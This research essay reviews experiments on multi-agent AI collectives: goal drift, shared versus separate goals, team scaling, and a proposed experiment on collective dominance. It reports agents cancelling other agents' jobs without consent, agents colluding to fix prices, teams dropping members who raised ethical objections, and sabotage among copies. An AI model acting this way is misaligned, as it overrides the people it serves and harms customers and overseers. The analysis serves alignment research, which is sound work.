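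Another option is continuous supervision. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a second AI agent trained to notice and correct drift during the work. Drift is hard to catch because it develops gradually through actions that each seem reasonable. A check at the end may find it only after the agent has wasted a lot of work. Supervision uses computing power, so a collective that relies on it has to use part of its output to keep even identical copies working toward one goal.

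Newer models may need less of this supervision. GPT-4o mini drifted under pressure that hardly affected 2025 models, and GPT-5.1 usually recovered even from another agent's drift. If this trend continues, giving every copy the same goal could become a reliable way to keep them in agreement, though not when they work for people who want different things.

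## Whether AI groups with one goal work better as they grow

Dai argues that conflicts of interest are the main limit on group size. If so, agents with one goal should outperform agents with separate goals by a margin that widens as groups grow. In the closest test so far, agents serving different people did worse than a single agent serving all of them. But many of the failures came from poor communication and planning, which also affect teams whose members share a goal.

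### One agent for everyone or one agent each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares the two arrangements in 77 scenarios across four settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a list of jobs overnight. They share a budget of tokens that is too small for all the jobs.
- Four programmers each want a correction merged into the same software before a deadline, but the testing machines cannot check every correction in time.
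- Urgent patients need appointments at a full clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine patient and find that patient a new time.
- Between 4 and 16 people share a food order or a booking. One of them makes a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

The table shows the results for two models when the agents in a team could message one another.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
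|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software: value of merged corrections, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and routine patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

With group orders, a single agent honoured the special request about twice as often as a team did.

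Larger teams had a smaller share of active members. When teams on the shared budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share that did any work on the jobs fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The average number of active agents therefore fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 with Sonnet 5 and rose only from 3.3 to 4 with GPT-5.6-sol. Teams with lower participation also tended to score lower. But the larger teams worked on different sets of jobs, so size may not explain the whole decline.

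With the shared budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. This interference looks like cheating, but runs with it usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because it freed tokens for more valuable work.

### Which fixes helped

In the shared-budget setting, the researchers added a lead agent and told it to maximise the total value of finished jobs. Teams with a lead beat leaderless teams at every size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people beat the single agent, but teams serving 16 did not. In the software setting, teams reached 97% when every agent, including the lead, knew the release manager's priorities and the lead dropped the least important correction. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a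 lead if they knew the priorities.

These fixes gave agents a common ranking of the work, which is close to a shared goal. The fixes that worked in the other two settings changed only procedures. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information they heard from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the rate for the single agent without those instructions.

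In group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but it had the message in view before ordering in only 47–67% of runs. Repeating failed Opus 5 runs without changes fixed 46% of them. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73%, while letting only a lead agent place the order did no better than repeating the runs.

The study does not isolate the effect of goals, because it varies the number of agents as well as the number of goals. A single agent also reads every request itself, while agents in a team have to share information. The study does not include a team of separate agents that are all given the goal of getting the best result for the whole group, so it can't show how much of the fall from 64% to 30% on the shared budget came from separate goals.

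A different experiment shows that agents with separate goals can coordinate very well when it is profitable. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. This supports Hanson's claim that coordination does not need shared values, though coordinating on prices would be bad for customers. The agents' similarity may also have helped, since each could expect the others to behave as it did.

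### What communication adds when the goal is the same

Two further experiments compare agents that work together with agents that work alone. All the agents have the same goal, so the experiments measure the value of communication, not of sharing a goal.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested identical agents on 25 unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Teams shared notes, failed attempts and scores through a common folder. Teams of three solved 4.6% of games, and teams of five solved 8.0%. Matching those rates would have taken 13 and 33 independent agents, or about 4.3 and 6.6 per team member.

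This is the best evidence here that teamwork can help more as a group grows, but it covers only two team sizes, and the larger team's successes came from only four games. In one of those games, 64 agents working alone all failed, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time.

Communication helped only under certain conditions. Independent agents did better when each could produce no more than about 400,000 tokens, because teams first had to put effort into coordinating. On programming tasks where partial solutions were hard to rank, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones. Park and colleagues think teams gain most when they can check whether a member's discovery is a real improvement. They also told each agent to try a different approach, and to keep some variation even after adopting a teammate's better one. The agents thus shared one goal while using varied methods,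 which honeybees cannot do without conflicts of interest.

In the second experiment, Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 software projects and let them talk on a shared forum. They found 266 flaws, while independent agents found 21. This gap overstates the team's advantage, because the team used 27 million tokens to the independent agents' 6.5 million, and about half of its flaws were in code that the independent agents had no instructions to search. In the code that both searched, they found a similar number of flaws per token. The team's main advantage was that its members could choose where to look, build tools and specialise. The team and the independent agents found only 12 flaws in common, so the two methods complemented each other.

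Teams can also fail to use the knowledge they have. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running other models, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Park and colleagues cite similar work by Pappu and colleagues, in which teams compromised between the views of experts and non-experts, which diluted the expertise.

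### When members depend on each other's work

Searching for flaws is easy to divide among agents, because one agent's mistake does not spoil another's work. Building a program together is harder. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. In each task, each agent had to add one feature to the same program. The two features were compatible but often required changes to the same code. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

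Messages reduced clashes between the agents' changes but did not make the pairs more successful. Although their goals were compatible, agents ignored questions, broke promises about what they would build and misjudged what their partners were doing.

Better tools removed much of the deficit. CooperBench's *Team harness ablation report* describes a later test on 50 pairs of features. A single agent completed 24 pairs, agents that could only exchange messages completed 13, and agents that could also share code as they worked completed 28. The difference between 24 and 28 could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 13 to 28 is substantial and occurred without any change in the agents' goals.

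Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. As teams of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents grew, they merged a much smaller fraction of their proposed code changes into the game. With 80 agents, they proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, and left most of them unfinished. Newer models merged most of their changes even in large teams. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did this mainly by keeping to their own files, while Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged their work.

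Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and every team produced a bad game. The merge rate therefore measures how smoothly the agents worked together, not the quality of what they built.

Whether adding agents helps also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) notes that accuracy rises steadily with team size on short, self-contained programming problems, but warns that such tests are a poor guide to longer work. According to Google Research's summary of its study, teams made large gains on tasks they could split into parallel parts, but extra agents often added little or made results worse when each step depended on the last. The study covers 260 configurations, according to Paliskara and colleagues.

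How a team of AI agents is organised can matter more than its model or its goal. Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, gave an old and a new team design the same models, time and task, which was to rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation. With the model Grok 4.5, the new team passed 80% of the tests in four hours, while Cursor had to stop the old one early. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the old team made 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one, and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts between them. Cursor was comparing its own designs, but both teams had the same goal, so a shared goal does not prevent this kind of waste.

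### Teams of a thousand agents or more

Some teams with a single goal have nevertheless become very large. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that formal checking took another 17 hours. This shows that current AI systems can organise work on this scale, but not whether 1,000 agents would have needed ten times as long or hardly any longer.

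The two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem allow a rough comparison. The first took dozens of agents 11 days, and the second took 1,000 agents 28.7 hours, so the larger team was about nine times faster. It also produced a third as many tokens and a proof one-seventh as long. But as Martin explains, the second team used a newer model and started with 47 results from the first proof, so its size was not its only advantage.

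The first project also shows that a shared goal is not enough. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that early attempts failed because agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that showed how each statement depended on others and which ones still needed proofs. The later team of 1,000 agents used a shared database instead. Each agent needed its own virtual machine, because more than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents on one machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power.

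Mathematical proof suits large teams unusually well because a computer can check each piece. Agents don't need to trust one another, and a correct proof from an agent with a different goal would be just as useful. These successes show that large teams can work, but not that they need a shared goal. In a business negotiation or a long research project without clear tests, honest reports from colleagues would matter more.

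More agents do not guarantee an answer either. In *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, Maier (2026) describes a public attempt on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. After about 20 hours, 117 agents had proved 457 minor results but were not demonstrably closer to the answer. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that extra agents mostly provide speed, and that their help with harder problems diminishes very quickly. The puzzle game that only teams could solve is a small-scale counterexample, but the effect of going from one agent to five is little evidence of the effect of going from 1,000 to 10,000.

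### Identical agents make identical mistakes

Copies of one model tend to act alike, so a single error can become a failure of the whole group. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of the code the same name. When agents had to share a queue for computing jobs with no way to coordinate, they all flooded it with requests. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

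This similarity weakens one of the main benefits of a large group, which is that members can catch one another's errors. Suppose five agents vote on an answer and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. If all five make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more copies does not help.

The cause is shared software and similar information, not a shared goal. A collective could give different models the same goal, start copies with different information, or tell each copy to try a different approach, as Park's team did. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more for this reason.

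### How a team can lose a value that its members hold

A group may also fail to act on values that developers trained into every member. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business problems either to one agent or to a team whose members had different roles and a common task. Ten came from areas where US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law, such as discriminatory lending. They scored each solution for business value and ethics. For the consultancy problems, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed the principles Anthropic uses to train its models.

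Teams running Opus 4.1 scored higher than single agents on business value but lower on ethics. Human raters gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the difference in the automated scores.

One cause was the division of labour, because agents with a narrow job, such as preparing financial projections, tended not to consider the ethics of the whole plan. When others objected, their colleagues ignored them and then dropped them from later emails. Policing in insect colonies stops cheaters, but this group excluded the members that kept to the values all the agents had learned.

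With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy problems and from 0.15 to 0.01 on a hospital treatment task, but remained at 0.14 on a news recommendation task. Shen and colleagues found no comparable gap for two GPT models. Better training can therefore help, but to keep its goal, a collective has to check what the whole group does as well as test each member.

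The study also somewhat supports the view that agreement helps. The researchers sampled 90 teams of 3 to 16 agents, some of which mixed ordinary agents with agents told to ignore ethics. The teams with the best combinations of business value and ethics often had only one kind of agent, which Shen and colleagues attribute to matching incentives. But uniform teams could look best at the two extremes even if agreement did nothing for coordination, because a team made up only of agents told to ignore ethics is likely to have the highest business score, and a team of only ordinary agents is likely to have the highest ethics score.

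### Failures of goals and failures of skill

A simple way to separate the two is to ask whether a failure would remain if every agent wanted the same result.

| Failure | Would it remain with one goal? | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Groups overlook facts that only one member knows | Yes, they already had one goal | A more capable model |
| Agents lose track of a long proof | Yes, they already had one goal | A shared map of the remaining work |
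| Two programmers make incompatible changes | Probably, since their goals were compatible | A way to share code while working |
| An agent places an order before reading a request | Probably, since it lacked the information | A block on ordering until it reads its messages |
| Nobody gives priority to the most valuable jobs | Perhaps not | A lead agent or a common ranking |
| Agents cancel one another's jobs without consent | Perhaps, if they disagree about which jobs matter most | Not tested separately |

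Most of these failures fit Shah's view that moving information around a large organisation is a major problem in itself. The sabotage among three copies whose tasks unavoidably conflicted was more clearly a failure of goals.

Newer models already merge more of their work and make better use of scattered facts. If this continues and agents rarely fail for lack of skill, conflicts of interest could cause a larger share of the remaining losses, as Dai would expect. But more skilled agents may also bargain better, which would reduce the losses from separate goals.

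### An experiment that would compare the two kinds of collective

None of these studies tests a collective that preserves its goals against one that lets them drift, and no published experiment seems to do so. A fair test would give every collective the same model, tools, information and computing budget, and vary only how it manages goals. Each could run a simulated software company for several hundred rounds. Agents would keep memories, take over one another's unfinished work and receive messages that favoured other aims, giving their goals many chances to drift.

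The test would need three kinds of collective:

1. In the goal-preserving collective, every agent tries to maximise the company's total profit. The collective tests its agents and regularly restarts them from a saved state.
2. In the second collective, all agents share a goal at any given moment, but the collective can replace it for everyone at once.
3. In the drift-tolerant collective, each agent starts with the aim of maximising its own earnings and may change that aim. Contracts, deposits and an arbitrator govern how agents deal with one another.

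Each collective's testing, restarts or arbitration would count against its own budget. The researchers would run all three with 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents and compare output per unit of computing power. They would also give agents private choices between helping the group and pursuing something else, because agents told to share a goal may not actually share it.

If the goal-preserving collective produced 2% more than the drift-tolerant one with 4 agents and 20% more with 256, that would support Dai's argument. If the lead stayed at 2% while output per agent fell sharply in both, communication would be the more likely limit on size. If the two collectives did equally well, agreeing on a goal would matter, but preserving it would add nothing to output. Changing which product customers want halfway through would test Hanson's concern that preserving a goal slows innovation.

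A second stage could test whether better coordination leads to dominance. In one version, the collectives would spend their earnings on a limited supply of computing power, as in Shulman's market. In another, each would own enough hardware to keep running no matter what its rivals did. A collective might take over the first market but only grow somewhat richer in the second.

Such an experiment would be expensive. If output typically varied by 20% from run to run, reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 63 runs of each collective at each size, or 756 runs total. In *Worse Together*, one pass through 74 scenarios with Opus 5 teams used about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. At that rate, 756 runs would use about 35 billion tokens, and runs with 256 agents over several hundred rounds would use far more. Paliskara and colleagues say most researchers cannot yet afford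 even experiments as large as theirs.
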